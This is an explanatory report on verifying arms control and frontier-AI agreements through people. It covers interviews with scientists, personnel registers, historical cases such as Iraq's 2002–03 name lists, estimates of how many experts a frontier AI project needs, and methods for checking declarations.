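# Interviewing scientists and monitoring key staff to verify arms control and AI agreements

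## What it means to verify an agreement through people

Verification means checking whether the other parties to an international agreement are keeping it. In arms control, most verification concerns objects. Inspectors count missiles, put seals on containers of uranium and compare satellite photographs of a site over time. Verification through people uses what a programme's staff know, who they are and where they work. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites that right as a precedent for agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them.

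The verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance with the agreement. The host state (usually called the prover in papers on AI) is the state whose compliance is being checked and whose people the verifier wants to talk to. A covered project is work that the agreement restricts or requires the host state to declare, such as a weapons programme or a large AI training run.

### Why a verifier would turn to people

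It is hard to tell what buildings and machines are for by looking at them. A fermentation plant can make vaccines or anthrax, and it looks the same from the road either way. The purpose of AI hardware is even harder to determine. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a satellite image shows the rough size of a data centre, but that general-purpose chips have many uses, so knowing the size and the hardware does not reveal what the owner is doing with them. The engineers who wrote the code do know, and they may also know when the project began, who ordered it, which attempts failed, and whether part of the work is done somewhere the inspectors have not seen.

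Some of the work that an AI agreement might ban would leave almost no physical trace. Scher cites a 2025 analysis which found that developers had worked out around half of the new algorithms behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s (Nvidia chips for AI work). He knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft therefore relies mainly on locating and watching chips to enforce limits on training, and on interviews, whistleblowers and similar means to enforce limits on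 research. But Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a team that wants to advance the state of the art will sooner or later need a machine large enough to be noticed.

People can also expose attempts to cheat the technical checks. To defeat a monitoring feature inside its AI chips, a state would need people to design the flaw, tamper with the chips, or swap a doctored design into the production line. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count each of those people as someone who might disclose or leak the cheating. Their case for using personnel rests entirely on the premise that large groups find it hard to collude without leaks. This case weakens if the violator uses a small group of loyal people and keeps them under surveillance.

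Verification through people weakens further if AI systems take over the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement enters into force, and a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts. Baker and colleagues reply that some humans would probably remain as managers, overseers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. That is true but only partly reassuring, because a technician who looks after the cooling can reveal that a hall full of chips exists but probably cannot say what the models inside it are working on.

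### Three tools, and two things that resemble them

In an interview, the verifier chooses the person and asks the questions. A personnel declaration is the host state's formal statement of who works on covered projects, ideally including each person's role and place of work. Monitoring jobs and movements means tracking where key personnel work and travel. Key personnel are the people without whom a covered project would stop or face a long delay.

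Declarations, monitoring and interviews support one another. Inspectors use the host state's declaration to choose whom to interview. Monitoring gives them questions to ask, such as why five specialists in the same narrow field left their university in the same month. If interviewees answer honestly or hide things poorly, inspectors can learn the names of people the state left off its list.

Whistleblowing also gets information from insiders. Baker and colleagues distinguish whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, from interviewees, who give one away by accident through an inconsistency or a poor lie. In practice the two can overlap, because a routine interview also gives employees a chance to report a violation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, worry that a determined government would physically or digitally block its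 employees from contacting a verifier, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a way around this. If the verifier interviews everybody, attending an interview does not single out the person who reports.

Espionage, by contrast, does not need the host state's cooperation, and the source may not even know that anyone is listening. It has a good record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work, as Baker and colleagues note. But a government that shows other states what its spies found may also reveal how they found it, so it can know of a violation and still be unable to use the knowledge in public. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. Sharing testimony from an official interview avoids revealing a spy network, but it may still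 expose the person interviewed.

These methods also differ in whether they need the host state's consent, though the division is not clean. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing among the methods a state can use alone, and interviews among those that need the suspected state's permission. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier can run a whistleblower programme without the host state, but that the practices that make it effective, above all regular meetings with employees, depend on the host state's cooperation.

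### Correct lists and complete lists

The IAEA judges whether a state's declarations are correct, meaning that everything in them is true, and complete, meaning that they omit nothing that belongs in them. Suppose a host state declares 400 people as the staff of its covered projects. Testing correctness is a finite task, since the verifier can meet each person, check their employment record and ask about their work. But even if every entry is true, the declaration is incomplete if another 30 people are doing forbidden work in an undeclared building. Checking the 400 won't reveal the other 30 unless one of the 400 tells the verifier about them.

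Wasil and colleagues list this kind of evasion for AI. A state could finish development in an organisation that it never registered as an AI developer. Inspectors could then question everyone at every registered company, get only truthful answers, and still not learn of the work.

This is because it is generally easier to show that something exists than to show that it does not. Harack and colleagues write that a state may be able to give a highly credible account of what a given team does, but would find it very hard to show that no team is doing a particular kind of work. Even an honest state faces this problem, because it has no document that proves it has no secret laboratory.

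A little arithmetic shows how slowly interviews build up confidence in an absence. Imagine a country with 10,000 people who have the relevant skills, 50 of whom secretly work on a banned project, and a verifier who interviews 200 of the 10,000 at random. The chance that at least one member of the hidden team turns up is

1 − (1 − 50/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.63.

With a hidden team of 10, the chance drops to about 0.18. These figures are only the chances of meeting such a person, who may then lie well, and they assume that the verifier's pool of 10,000 contains the hidden team. But one engineer with convincing documents might be enough to establish that the team exists. Random sampling is a poor way to pick interviewees, and a verifier with good intelligence would do better, but the figures show roughly why a run of clean interviews is weak evidence of compliance when the suspected team is small.

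Harack and colleagues describe a process in which verifiers start from declarations, because these contain concrete claims that can be tested. At the same time, verifiers search for omissions and inconsistencies. They also track any input whose total quantity is finite and known, since the more of it the declared activities use, the less remains for a hidden project. Harack and colleagues have computing power in mind, but the same reasoning applies to people to the extent that the necessary experts are few and identifiable. If a verifier can account for the working time of nearly all of them, a secret project can only draw on the rest. Scher thinks the skills to advance frontier AI are rare enough at present that verifiers would have a limited group of people to monitor, at least while humans remain the main drivers of progress.

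### The price of openness

Information that proves compliance may also expose secrets that the host state has good reason to keep. This is called the transparency-security trade-off. For example, a verifier needs a complete list of a country's best weapons designers or AI researchers and where they work, but a rival intelligence service could use the same list to recruit them, hack their computers or kill them. A government that has complied with the agreement may therefore refuse to hand over the list, and outsiders cannot tell its refusal from that of a government hiding a violation.

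Iraq is the standard example of how people can mistake the motive for a state's secrecy. Harack and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz's article *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018), write that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared that they would learn about the security apparatus around him and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime.

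On their account, how bad the trade-off is depends on how sensitive the information is and how much the method reveals beyond what the agreement requires. It also depends on what the other side's spies already know, since a state loses nothing by disclosing what its rival has. For interviews, Baker and colleagues propose limiting questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on in advance. This would protect trade and military secrets but make interviews less useful, because an inspector who may ask only about declared training runs could not follow up on a stray remark about a colleague's transfer to an unfamiliar institute.

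### Where verifiers have tried it

The historical cases differ mainly in what the host state wanted. The Security Council compelled Iraq to let UNSCOM, the UN body inspecting its chemical, biological and missile programmes, question Iraqi scientists and officials from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, entered Iraq alongside the IAEA in November 2002 with a right to interview Iraqis in private and abroad, and American-led investigators kept questioning scientists until 2004. From the mid-2000s, Iran largely refused to let the IAEA question the scientists the agency linked to suspected weapons work. South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and let IAEA inspectors talk to the programme's former staff. Libya gave inspectors similar access after it renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991,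 foreign governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian work so that they would not sell their skills, a policy called redirection.

### What the AI proposals contain

Interviews became a regular part of proposals for verifying AI agreements between 2024 and 2026. Wasil and colleagues include semi-structured interviews with key personnel in their proposed inspections of AI developers. Baker and colleagues name six largely independent layers of verification, three of which work through personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms and ranks interviews fourth in priority among eight for detecting covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering.

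The proposals are less detailed on the other two tools and agree less about them. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations and individuals declare themselves to the verifier and accept monitoring, which could extend to inspector-supervised software on their work devices and secure workplaces without personal phones. Harack and colleagues think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible.

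In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most optimistic assessment of interviews. They rate their feasibility as "High" and estimate that states could design and introduce them in less than a year, because interviews have precedents and need no new technology. Most of the technical mechanisms in the report would need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart also value the flexibility of interviews, which can test a loosely worded safety commitment, whereas a technical check can often confirm only a narrow claim about a model.

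The "High" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. It assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The rating measures how soon inspectors could start asking questions, not whether they would get true answers, which Harack and colleagues doubt when the stakes are high. The shared interest in interviews across the six works discussed here is also weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be, because Scher is an author of four of them and other authors also appear on more than one.

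A verifier would have to work in roughly this order. It would first estimate how many people a covered project requires, to tell whether a declaration of 80 names is plausible. It would then get the names and find a way to notice when those people change jobs, travel or drop out of sight. It needs all of this to know whom to question and about what. It then has to judge whether the answers are true, possibly with a minder in the room (a host-state official who sits in on the interview or controls the person speaking). It also has to protect people who may face prison or worse for what they said, or for what their government suspects they said. The law constrains every step, because a democracy that signs such an agreement still owes its scientists privacy and the freedom to change employers.

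## How many people a frontier AI project depends on

A verifier needs to know how many people a single frontier AI project requires and how many people in the world could do that work. If a project needs 200 people and only 1,000 are capable of the work, a secret project has to recruit a fifth of them, and somebody will probably notice their absence. If 70,000 are capable, the same project takes about 0.3% of them, and their departures look like ordinary job changes.

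### Counts from 150 to tens of millions

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate the second number in their notes to Article IX of their draft treaty, the article on verifying a research ban. They give several figures because the answer depends on how skilled a person must be to be of interest to a verifier.

They estimate that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, citing an August 2025 interview with David Luan, who then ran Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. In the interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Alex Heath asked how many people could conceive and carry out the training of a frontier model as a whole. Luan replied that he would trust "probably sub-150" people with a very large computing budget. He said about 500 others would be extremely valuable on a project that already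 had enough of the 150, and agreed that the total was probably below 1,000.

To estimate the number of technical staff at the top AI companies, Scher and colleagues counted the names that six developers had published with their models. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google 1,135 to Gemini 1.5, and Meta 559 to Llama 3. The three Chinese lists were much shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The six lists add up to 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues raised the total to about 5,000, so nearly half of it is an allowance for other companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that do not publish enough detail.

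Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but give no source. They put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions, based on rough indicators such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the 4.8 million students who have taken a popular online course in machine learning. They count chip companies separately, and think that only a few thousand of the 896,000 people employed by ten of these companies may be crucial researchers.

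### What is wrong with the counts

Contributor lists are an unreliable way to count experts. Companies decide whom to credit, and a long list may include people who managed data, tested the product or handled legal questions. Google's list is almost seven times as long as Moonshot's, which probably reflects different crediting practices as well as different staffing. Someone who changed employers between two releases could be on both lists. But the lists omit people who work only on unreleased models and anyone in a military or intelligence laboratory, and a verifier would most want to find both groups. The lists also date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have hired heavily since.

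They are more useful as evidence about the size of one project. Three Chinese developers each named fewer than 200 people on models that competed with those of rivals with much larger staffs. A government planning a secret project could take that as a rough upper limit on the staff it would need to build a similarly competitive model, if it had the chips.

Luan's figure of 150 has a different weakness, because he was describing whom he would trust. An employer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants somebody who has done it before. A government that is secretly breaking a treaty might accept two failed runs. The number of people who could succeed on the third attempt must be larger than 150, and none of these estimates covers it. Luan also gave his figure off the cuff, as an employer who recruited from this group, while explaining why its members' pay was rational.

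He qualified the number himself. Heath records him saying that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. They reached the frontier by working on the right problems alongside people who already knew how to train large models. So a list of experts that was complete when an agreement took effect could be missing some of the field's best people four years later.

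### Why the skill might stay with a few people

The main argument for a small number is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) gives an example from Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Iranian engineers had the information and materials to make centrifuges, but many of the machines broke apart. They eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that could unbalance a machine spinning at 60,000 revolutions per minute or more. Anyone who had worked in a successful programme could have told them that the technicians needed gloves.

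MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They think that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in an important though qualified sense, lose the ability to make these weapons. A version of their study is a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes estimates from interviews with American designers. One said the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another said about seventy. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write the craft down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

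Luan describes AI work similarly. In ordinary software, one engineer can build the save button while another handles cloud storage. But a frontier model is a single product, and choices at one stage of training interact unpredictably with choices at every other stage. Someone has to judge how these choices will combine, and Luan would rather have ten of the best people for this than a hundred average ones.

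A project with a small core of experts can still need a large staff. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but MacKenzie attributes much of it to engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and ended up needing several times that number.

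This is encouraging for a verifier, because a secret AI project that needs ten of Luan's 150 might also need a hundred or more other engineers. Some of them will know what they are building, and they too could reveal it.

The Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear bombs without much contact with designers from earlier programmes, so a lack of experienced people does not necessarily stop a determined state. It did slow them down. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. MacKenzie concedes that his interviewees had a motive to stress judgement and experience, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time. AI researchers would probably lose less time than bomb designers did, because they can try an idea on a small model in a few hours.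 But they have few chances to practise on the largest training runs, where small-scale results are least reliable.

### What the hiring contest shows

AI companies have behaved as though the skill were scarce. In June 2025 four researchers left OpenAI for a new superintelligence team at Meta, and Gurman and Wagner (2025) linked the move to a contest in which companies offered packages worth millions of dollars. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* that by December Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and OpenAI were hand-delivering soup to people they hoped to hire. Earlier reports in the contest described signing bonuses of $100 million, though that figure is disputed.

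High pay is weaker evidence of irreplaceable skill than it seems. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips will pay a great deal for someone who uses them slightly better, even if a lower-paid person could have done the same work more slowly. The pay reflects what a few months' lead is worth to a company, but a lead that small might not matter to a secret government project.

Meta's results since then are a better test. The company began its recruiting drive after losing its lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to DeepSeek, according to *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). Meta had the money, the chips and now the researchers, but its first model after rebuilding the team, Muse Spark, trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*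 treats this as a short-term setback from starting again with a new team. Kantrowitz reports that Meta was renting models from its competitors when it released the next version, which it called competitive with leading models at a lower price.

One explanation is that much of the skill belongs to teams that have worked together. This fits MacKenzie's finding that senior bomb designers reviewed every proposal and taught junior designers face to face. If this explanation is right, a verifier should worry more when eight colleagues leave a company within a month than when one famous researcher resigns. But Meta's experience is also evidence against the idea that a few people hold most of the skill. The two models that outscored Muse Spark came from Chinese companies, so a list of the researchers Silicon Valley was bidding for would have missed the people who built those models.

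### How quickly the skill spreads

People who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Luan led research teams at OpenAI and then a language-model project at Google, founded the start-up Adept, moved to Amazon, and left in 2026 after less than two years, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. His colleagues at each company had the chance to learn from him.

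Outsiders can also rebuild a method from what they read and hear. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes researchers gossiping, moving from labs with plenty of computing power to labs with less, and reconstructing frontier methods from public information. It cites case studies of outsiders, including a small team of academics, who broadly reproduced frontier labs' breakthroughs. Epoch AI thinks the mere news of a breakthrough may help other labs reproduce it sooner, because they then know the effort will be worthwhile. MacKenzie describes the same effect in nuclear history, when Britain's first test in 1952 helped persuade the French government that the bomb was within its reach.

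Changes in method also help newcomers. Luan thinks DeepSeek caught up by going straight to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, while established labs had spent years on techniques that mattered less after the change.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes rankings based on people's votes between the answers of two anonymous models. In March 2026 Anthropic scored highest at 1,503, while OpenAI scored 1,481, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. The scores work like chess ratings, so the 79-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. Votes on everyday questions probably understate the gap on the hardest tasks. The best closed model was also 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight one, up from 0.5% in August 2024, so the followers had not steadily caught up. Even so, at least six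 companies in two countries had staff who could build a model of roughly this standard.

A secret project also needs fewer experts if it starts from an open-weight model that somebody else has trained. And a government can train its own experts. Carrigan found that states with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to learn, often under a civilian energy programme, and then brought them home. A verifier who followed only the established names in AI could miss experts trained this way.

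The evidence suggests that few people can lead the field but many more could follow a year or two behind. This is a problem for an agreement that halts progress, because a violator would only have to catch up with a frontier that has stopped moving and then go a little further. A long halt would help the verifier, though, if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that unused skill fades. How much skill would fade depends on how much AI work the agreement still allows.

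### When AI systems do the research

All these headcounts assume that people do the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from below 1% in February. This refers to work at a level Anthropic calls AL4, where Claude leads under human supervision. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

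Other measurements support the same conclusion but cover narrower skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The work of Luan's 150 people is closer to deciding what to investigate, which is harder than reproducing a result.

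If frontier AI projects need fewer people, a verifier's work could become easier. In one future Anthropic describes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans still set the direction. Each of the 100 would know a large part of the project, and a verifier could interview them all in a few weeks. But this helps only with declared projects. A hidden project would shrink too, to the kind of small, loyal team that is least likely to leak.

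The other possibility is that skill stops being tied to people. Tacit knowledge protects a secret because each new team has to learn it again, through practice or from someone who has it. If a model has absorbed the same judgement, anyone who steals or downloads the model file and has the chips to run it also has the skill. Monitoring people would then reveal little, and verifiers would have to track the chips and the models.

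The 26% figure doesn't show which of these is happening. Even if it measures human working time, and the work Claude leads now needs no people at all, a project that used to need 200 people would still need 148. The remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over, and The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. More importantly, Claude does this work inside a company full of experienced researchers, who choose the problems and notice when a result looks wrong, so the figure doesn't show what a team of novices could do with the same model. Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 gives some reason to doubt that they could do as much, because it bought advanced equipment and weapons-related software from abroad and was still short of skilled people.

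People will probably remain worth watching for the next few years, but it matters how quickly AI systems take over research. In their draft, Scher and colleagues judged that AI systems as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance research much by themselves. They also warned that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. If AI systems were used heavily for research, a verifier would have to do the harder check.

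### The inspectorate's workload

The number of inspectors that an interview programme needs is

people × interviews per year × inspector-days per interview ÷ working days per year.

We assume one interview per person per year, four inspector-days per interview (for example, two inspectors who each spend one day preparing and one day on the interview and the report), and 220 working days a year.

| Group | People | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors |
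|---|---|---|---|
| Luan's narrow group | 150 | 600 | 3 |
| Technical staff at top companies | 5,000 | 20,000 | 91 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280,000 | 1,273 |
| People with basic skills (taking 10 million) | 10,000,000 | 40,000,000 | about 182,000 |

Three people could do the first job from a single office, and an international agency could easily interview 5,000 people. Interviewing 70,000 would need a large new organisation, which is conceivable for an agreement between the United States and China, but the last job would be absurd to attempt. These figures leave out interpreters, analysts, managers and long journeys, so the real staff might be two or three times as large.

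A verifier could also interview some groups more often than others. If each year it interviewed the 150 four times, the other 4,850 technical staff once, and a random 5% of the remaining 65,000 conference attendees once, it would need 159 inspectors to conduct 8,700 interviews.

The larger groups are probably the relevant ones, because the draft treaty provides for interviews with people who used to work on restricted topics and people now working in adjacent fields. Neither category has a natural boundary, so the inspectors' workload depends mostly on where the parties draw one. The calculation also assumes that the verifier already has the names, so it leaves out the time needed to find people such as a student who joined the field last year or an engineer whose employer has never published a model.

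## Declaring who works on covered projects

The quickest way for a verifier to get the names of project staff is to require the host state to supply them, but arms control treaties rarely do this. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declares chemicals, plants and the companies that own or run them. Neither agreement requires a list of the scientists and engineers who work at these sites, although both require the inspectorate to give each state the names of the inspectors.

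Iraq is the main exception. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone currently or formerly associated with Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes.

### What Iraq handed over

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, sent Iraq the request for names on 12 December 2002. Five days earlier, Iraq had submitted a 12,000-page declaration of its programmes. It had left names out of several chapters, explaining that it expected a separate request for them. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) suggested that Iraq work down a pyramid from programme leaders through managers, scientists and engineers to technicians, leaving out the basic layer of workers.

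The list arrived on 28 December. According to a press statement published by the IAEA (2002), it contained over 500 names across all four fields. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003), who was responsible for three of the fields, counted 117 names for chemical weapons, 120 for biological weapons and 156 for missiles. That makes 393, and the rest were probably nuclear staff. He called the list "an inadequate response". It omitted some people whom Iraq itself had named in earlier declarations, and many whom UNSCOM had interviewed or found in Iraqi documents.

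At the end of January, *Hans Blix, Chief U.N. weapons inspections report on Iraq* (Blix, 2003) compared Iraq's list of roughly 400 names with the more than 3,500 that UNSCOM had collected in the 1990s. Iraq had by then added about 80 names, bringing its list to about one-seventh the length of UNSCOM's. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because UNSCOM's total could include ordinary workers whom Blix had told Iraq to leave out.

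The chemical figures are harder to excuse. In a working document of 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC noted that Iraq had listed fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for its entire chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's databases listed over 325 people who had done research or held responsible production jobs at a single site, the Muthanna State Establishment. On 14 March, four days before the inspectors left, Iraq sent 183 more chemical names, according to the IAEA (2003). Even if none were duplicates, Iraq had named at most 314 people for the whole programme, still fewer than UNMOVIC knew of at Muthanna.

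Most of the lists also stopped at 1991, so UNMOVIC could not use them to find out what these people had done since inspectors left in 1998. The exception was a list of 685 people in Iraq's then-current missile programmes.

Some of the later names were more useful. In February Iraq identified people who had helped destroy weapons in 1991, when it claimed to have got rid of them without inspectors present. In a speech carried by CNN (2003), Blix reasoned that if Iraq had such detailed information about the participants, it must also have records of how much they destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* records that some of these people had destroyed anthrax, but that the inspectors left before they could interview them.

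Iraq's lists were badly incomplete, but American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, so the gaps were poor evidence that Iraq still had them. A government may leave out names because its records are bad, its officials are obstructive, or it fears how foreign intelligence services will use the names. Some Iraqi commentators called the request for names a spying operation. Blix replied that a good list could help Iraq's case. If the people who had once worked on a banned programme now had civilian jobs, this would lend some support to Iraq's claim that the programme had ended.

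### Who belongs on the register

An AI agreement would need its own rule for deciding which staff must be declared. It could select them by role, as Blix's pyramid did, but employers choose job titles, and several AI companies call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". A role-based rule would therefore have to describe duties, such as designing training runs or preparing training data.

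Access is easier to check because computer systems record what each account is permitted to do. The register could include anyone whose account can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or change the code that trains it. This rule would include some security administrators who know little about AI, and would miss a chief scientist who directs the work in meetings but has no such account.

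The register could also include anyone with authority over computing power, such as people who can assign more than 1,000 chips to a job. This group is small and includes executives and government officials who might be needed to divert chips to a secret project. But the rule would miss researchers who test new algorithms on a handful of chips.

The register should include anyone who meets at least one of these rules, because each rule misses some people. If an AI system has its own account, the register should name the person responsible for it. Otherwise a team could do covered work through accounts for which nobody is responsible.

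Each entry needs enough detail for the verifier to compare it with other records.

| Entry | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full name in the original script, and any earlier names | Match the person with papers, payrolls and older lists |
| Permanent identity number | Tell apart people who share a name |
| Employer and supervisor | Notice a team that reports to an undeclared organisation |
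| Duties and covered project | Choose whom to interview |
| Code for the place of work | Compare the entry with building access logs |
| Computer accounts and permissions | Compare the entry with records of who ran what |
| Start and end dates, previous job and next job | Follow people who leave |

The register should leave out home addresses and family details, since they don't help to test compliance and could be used to threaten the people listed. Harack and colleagues warn that even a person's place of work can be a security concern. That is a reason to identify workplaces by site codes, which the verifier looks up only when it needs to.

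People who leave should stay on the register for some years, with their new employer listed. UNMOVIC asked Iraq for employment records from 1998 onwards because it had people's names but didn't know what they were doing by then.

It seems reasonable for states to update the register every month and to give notice within a week when key personnel leave. By comparison, Iraq had to declare its monitored sites, including their personnel, every six months. States that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens its access to information and places, report once a year. Some also volunteer information every quarter or month, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). Annual reports would be too slow for AI, because a team could assemble, finish a training run and disperse between reports. If the register covers 5,000 people and 15%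 of them are replaced each year, the verifier would have to process about 29 arrivals and departures a week, which a small office could do.

### Names, codes or headcounts

A register of names is the most useful kind of declaration to a verifier and the most dangerous to hand over. The verifier can check names against evidence that the host state doesn't control, such as conference programmes, and can notice when somebody disappears from public view. States submit their declarations to the IAEA in confidence, as Krawec notes, and the verifier of an AI agreement could similarly restrict the register to a small unit that answers inspectors' queries without giving them copies. But this wouldn't reassure the United States and China if they verified each other's compliance directly, because each would be giving its register to a rival government.

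Coded identities are a compromise in which the host state gives each person a permanent number and declares their duties, site and dates, but withholds their name. The host state could later claim that a number belonged to whichever person suited it. Cryptographic escrow would prevent this. Harack and colleagues describe it for sensitive facilities, but it would also work for people.

For each person, the host state takes the full entry, adds a long random number and runs the result through a mathematical function that produces a short digital fingerprint. It gives the verifier only the fingerprints. The verifier can't recover a name from a fingerprint, and the host state can't change an entry afterwards without changing its fingerprint. If the verifier later comes across an unfamiliar researcher in a paper, it can ask whether she is on the register. If she is, the host state reveals her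 entry and random number, and the verifier checks that they produce a fingerprint it already has. If the host state can't do this, she was not on the register, and the host state has to explain what she does.

The drawback is that the host state learns from each question whom the verifier is interested in. The host state could also pad the register with entries for people who do no covered work, in case the verifier asks about them. To guard against padding, the verifier could pick fingerprints at random and ask to meet the people they represent.

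A declaration that gives only a headcount reveals the least. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already exchange yearly reports on their biodefence laboratories that include the numbers of scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff. A verifier can compare a headcount with the size of a building or a payroll, but can't tell from it whether the same people work there from month to month. If 50 experienced researchers move to a secret laboratory and 50 new graduates replace them, the headcount doesn't change.

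A mixture of names, codes and headcounts would probably work best. AI companies have already published the names of many leading researchers alongside their models, so declaring these people by name would reveal little. Codes would suit the other technical staff and anyone in a military laboratory, and a headcount is enough for guards, cleaners and caterers.

### Checking the list against other records

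UNMOVIC could tell that Iraq's lists were incomplete because it had inherited seven years of UNSCOM's interviews and documents. A new AI verifier would have no such records, so it should start building its own list before the agreement takes effect.

The IAEA's Open Source Information System is a model for doing this from public sources. It collects news, journal articles, government publications and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country, facility and author. Analysts then check the labels by hand. Krawec proposes a similar database for AI and rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without any state's consent. She is mainly interested in models and hardware, but the papers and conference proceedings she would collect also contain thousands of names.

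Once the agreement is in force, the verifier can ask for the declared organisations' internal records. Payrolls can reveal an engineer who is missing from the register, unless the host state pays her through a university or a shell company. Building access logs can also help. If they show that 430 different badges opened the doors of a site with 400 declared staff, some of the extra 30 will belong to visitors or repairmen, but the verifier can ask about each one.

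Computer account logs are probably the hardest of these records to falsify without disrupting the work. Large software projects record who changed each line of code, because engineers need this to find mistakes, and shared chip clusters record who started each job. A team could hide members by sharing accounts, but it would then lose track of who did what. It could also leave more of the work to AI systems.

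The host state supplies all these records and can alter any of them. Having several still helps the verifier, because the host state has to alter them consistently. If it deletes an engineer from the payroll, it must also remove her badge entries, her account and her changes to the code, and then explain who did the work. For a similar purpose, UNMOVIC asked Iraq for original documents on budgets and on the employment of particular individuals.

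### Estimating how many people are missing

A verifier with its own list can also estimate how many people are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the host state declares 1,000 people, the verifier has an independent list of 400 people who do covered work, and 320 people are on both. The declaration therefore includes 80% of the people on the independent list. If that list is a fair sample of everybody on covered projects, the declaration includes about 80% of everybody, so the total is

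1,000 × 400 ÷ 320 = 1,250.

This leaves about 250 undeclared people. The verifier already has 80 of them on its list, and the other 170 are on neither its list nor the declaration. Chance alone could move the estimate by about 50 either way.

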